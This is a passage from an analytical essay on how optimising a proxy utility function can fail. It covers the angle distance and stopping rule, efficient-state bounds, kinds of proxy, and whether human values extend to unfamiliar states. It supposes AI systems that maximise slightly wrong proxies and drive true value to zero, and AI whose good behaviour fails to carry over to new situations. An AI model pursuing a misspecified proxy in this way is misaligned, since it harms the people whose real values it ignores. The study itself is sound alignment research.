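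Wentworth's objection to starting from closeness targeted this limit on the angle. In the discussion of the paper, another reader worried that two reward functions could form a small angle by agreeing on a huge number of improbable states, even if they disagreed on the few that matter. One of the researchers defended weighting all states and actions equally, because agreement on most of them is evidence that the proxy generalises. By this measure, the reward for dead snakes was never close to what the officials wanted.

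This answers the snake example well, but a proxy that agrees with the true utility on most states can still lead to disaster. Suppose an agent chooses once among a million options, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The proxy scores every option correctly except one worthless option, which it scores 2. The angle between the proxy and the true utility is only about 0.2 degrees, yet an agent that maximises the proxy picks that option and gets 0 when it could have had 1.

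The stopping rule does much better here. If the agent starts by choosing at random and knows the correct angle, it stops when nearly all its choices are good and the bad option still has a probability of about four in a million. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the training data or from expert judgments. But in this example, experts who checked a thousand random options would almost certainly miss the bad one and conclude that the angle was zero. The rule would then never stop the agent.

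Another reader thought the rule would stop too soon to be useful. In a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right, the first improvements also make Mario more likely to fall into a pit. An agent that had to allow that falling into pits might be the true goal would stop before the first obstacle. Someone replied that a limit on the angle excludes goals so opposed to the proxy, but conceded that how to obtain such a limit was a big question and that none of the existing ideas looked good enough.

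The angle is one of a family of distances defined in *STARC*, and the mathematics doesn't make it the only reasonable choice. These distances agree with one another only to within constant factors, which can be large. Between two lists of a million numbers, the largest gap can be 1,000 times the root-mean-square gap, so a proxy can be close by one distance and far away by another. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. Wentworth's objection therefore holds for a maximiser, because a small angle doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe. The angle is useful for an optimiser that can stop, if someone can establish what it is.

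### The right values in the wrong proportions

Yudkowsky's imagined minds each lack something that people value. A proxy that includes everything people value but trades those things off differently is a harder case for Wentworth, because its error may be as large in everyday life as in unfamiliar states.

Cross and colleagues, who gave the example of the restaurant manager, prove exactly how much harm such a proxy can do. A state is efficient if no attribute that people value can increase without another decreasing. If the attributes of the feasible states are bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute brings true utility down to η or below if and only if some efficient state has true utility of η or less.

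Any such proxy leads to an efficient state, so true utility can't end up below its value at the worst efficient state. Conversely, for any efficient state, some increasing function ranks it first. Roughly, that function falls steeply with any shortfall from the state and rises only slightly with any excess.

In one of their examples, the true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. How much harm this mismatch does depends on which states are feasible. Suppose neither a nor b can be negative.

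| Feasible states | Best true utility | True utility of the proxy's choice | Worst true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² at most 1 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0 |
| a + b at most 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b exactly 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy does worst in the last row, where the agent has to spend its whole budget. Every state is then efficient, and the proxy ranks the worst one highest. Cross and colleagues show that such a total catastrophe requires a feasible state that, compared with any other, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. They consider this possible but "not terribly natural".

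None of this conflicts with the two-epsilon bound, because the proxy's error is the difference between a and b, which can be as large as 1. Whether that error occurs among familiar states depends on the data. If some familiar states have plenty of a and no b, the proxy is badly wrong about them. If a and b always come in equal amounts in ordinary life, both functions equal 3a there and the data can't distinguish them.

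Comparisons may expose the proxy's mistake even when the scores nearly agree. When a and b are both 0.5, the true utility and the proxy are both 1.5. Replacing 0.01 of a with 0.01 of b lowers the true utility to 1.49 but raises the proxy to 1.51. Someone who checked only the scores would find an error of 0.02 and might be satisfied, but asking people which state they prefer would show that the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order, as long as people can detect such a small difference.

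In a weighted sum, the rate of exchange between a and b is the same everywhere, so a comparison between two ordinary states reveals how the proxy will go wrong in extraordinary ones. Wentworth's slogan doesn't fit this case, because the proxy's rate of exchange is already wrong in ordinary states.

But the rate of exchange may change. Suppose a restaurant's true utility is meals times satisfaction, with each equal to 1 on an ordinary night. Let the proxy be 1.01 × meals + satisfaction − 1.01. When both quantities are between 0.9 and 1.1, the proxy is off by at most 0.011. On an ordinary night, it also has almost the right rate of exchange.

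Now suppose the manager can choose any amounts of meals and satisfaction that add up to at most 2. The best choice is one unit of each, which has a true utility of 1 and a proxy score of 1. But 2 units of meals and no satisfaction has a proxy score of 1.01, so the manager serves twice as many meals, nobody enjoys them, and the true utility is 0. The proxy includes both attributes and is nearly perfect on every familiar state, yet it leads to the worst outcome.

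This second restaurant is a clear case of what Wentworth describes. The two cases differ in whether ordinary life reveals the rates of exchange that hold elsewhere, and often it may not. For example, people who have always had discovery and the excitement of discovery together have had little chance to learn how much either is worth alone.

### Which proxies are close everywhere?

Neth distinguishes several kinds of proxy, and they differ in how easily they can be close to the true utility everywhere.

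| Kind of proxy | Example | When it is close everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Subset: leaves out some features | x for x + y | The omitted features make little difference at any reachable state |
| Simpler form: uses the same features in a simpler way | x + y for αx + βy | The simpler form still fits when the features are extreme |
| Correlated: uses different features that tend to go with the right ones | y for x | The correlation holds at every reachable state |

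A simpler form can easily be close to the true utility function everywhere. For example, a weighted sum of bounded features stays close if its weights are only slightly wrong. But the restaurant example shows that this isn't guaranteed, since a sum can approximate a product well on ordinary nights and very badly in other situations.

A proxy that includes only some of the features that matter is much less likely to be close to the true utility function everywhere. Neth discusses a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which maximising such a proxy with limited resources drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Turner gives a similar reason for expecting a future without human values to be nearly worthless. A decent universe takes resources, and using those resources for something else would serve most goals better.

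Minimising the omitted features doesn't always make things worse than they are now, so Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse. A university department that maximises its number of publications meets the condition if no quantity of insignificant papers could match the value of its present research. The planner who ignores beauty meets it when starting from ⟨3, 3⟩, because every feasible state without beauty is worth less than that. Some of those states are worth more than ⟨2, 2⟩, so a planner starting there doesn't meet it.

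Actual Balance depends only on how the true utility ranks states, so it doesn't require a scale. The bound adds that such a proxy must be far from the true utility however its scores are rescaled. When the planner starts from ⟨3, 3⟩, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, a loss of 1.75, so the proxy's uniform error is at least half that loss, 0.875, under any nondecreasing rescaling.

The planner could foresee this failure by comparing two equally happy towns, one beautiful and one ugly, which the proxy wrongly treats as equal. People who use a subset proxy may know what they are leaving out, so they can understand the reason for the error even if a state with no beauty at all is unfamiliar.

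Correlated proxies, such as the count of dead snakes, fit Wentworth's account best. The correlation may be very strong in all the available data and still depend on conditions that optimisation changes. But a correlated proxy can also fail among familiar states, as it did for the reader who counted pages. So for each kind of proxy, great harm requires a large error, and the error often goes uncorrected because the states are unfamiliar.

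If most of the danger comes from unfamiliar states, evidence about how well AI systems generalise becomes very relevant. Carlsmith separates the worry that AI systems have motivations unlike those of humans from the worry that their good behaviour won't carry over to new situations. He takes some comfort about the second from the success of current systems and of machine learning more broadly. That success is evidence about the new situations those systems have met, but an AI with slightly wrong values might be safe as a chatbot and dangerous as a robot, because a robot can reach many more states where the error matters.

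### Do values extend to unfamiliar states?

Every definition of the error so far requires the true utility to have a definite value at each state. Wentworth questions this assumption in the reply to Carlsmith. In what Wentworth calls the hard version of the problem, there may be no clear, privileged answer to what an agent's values are in very unfamiliar circumstances, even by the agent's own standards.

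Suppose A values friendship, and technology makes it possible to copy and merge minds. Merging with a friend could be the highest form of friendship or the end of it, and A's judgments so far may fit both answers equally well. If so, several possible utility functions for A would agree on everything familiar but differ on merged minds.

Epsilon then has a different value for each extension of A's values. Suppose a world of merged minds is worth 1 on one extension and 0.3 on another. A proxy that scores it 0.65 is wrong by 0.35 on both, and any other score is wrong by more than that on at least one. Neither data from ordinary life nor a perfect learning algorithm could reduce this error, because the candidates for the true utility differ.

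The choice of proxy still matters. Suppose the best familiar state is worth 0.6 on both extensions. A maximiser that scores the merged world 0.65 will choose it, and loses 0.3 if the less favourable extension is right. A more pessimistic maximiser that scores it 0.3 will stay with the familiar state, and loses 0.4 if the favourable extension is right. If neither extension is right, there is no fact about which maximiser made the mistake.

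Carlsmith's usual answer is to define a person's values as those they would hold on reflection. Some idealised process would turn a confused, inconsistent person into someone with coherent values that they endorse. If the process always produced the same values, there would be a single true utility even for states that nobody has considered. Epsilon would then have a definite value, but measuring it would mean predicting the result of a process that nobody has completed.

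Carlsmith accepts that the idea has serious problems, and doesn't assume that reflection converges. Small differences in people's psychology might lead them to different values after reflection. If slightly different values also lead to very different futures under extreme optimisation, most people would be unenthusiastic about the ideal future of almost anyone else. We would then have to specify whose utility "the true utility" is, since a proxy with a small epsilon for one person could have a large one for another.

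Conversely, people with quite different starting points might all reach the same values, even though any remaining error in those values would be disastrous. Their convergence would provide a single utility function to measure epsilon against, but it would not make epsilon any smaller.

Carlsmith also considers dropping reflection from the definition and comparing the values the agents actually pursue. This avoids having to predict the outcome of reflection, but people's actual values may contradict one another, and it is then unclear what optimising them would mean. A reader of Grace's essay raised the related difficulty that people don't know what they really want in unfamiliar situations, so there may be nothing ready-made for an AI to learn. Teaching it how people would like to deliberate doesn't avoid the problem, because deciding which kinds of deliberation are good enough is itself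 a hard philosophical and social project.

Some judgments about unfamiliar states may still hold. Neth points out that Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, and that the ordering can be incomplete. People may have no settled view on merged minds and still be sure that an endless replay is worse than the world they live in. Suppose every reasonable extension of their values assigns the replay a utility of at most 0.05 and the best reachable state at least 0.9. A proxy that ranks the replay first must then have a uniform error of at least 0.425 relative to every such extension.

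The incomprehensible galactic civilisation that Yudkowsky would count as a success is harder to assess. It might score close to 1 under some extensions of present human values and far lower under others. A proxy that led there could have a small epsilon under the first set of extensions and a large one under the rest, without anyone's current values determining which extensions to use.
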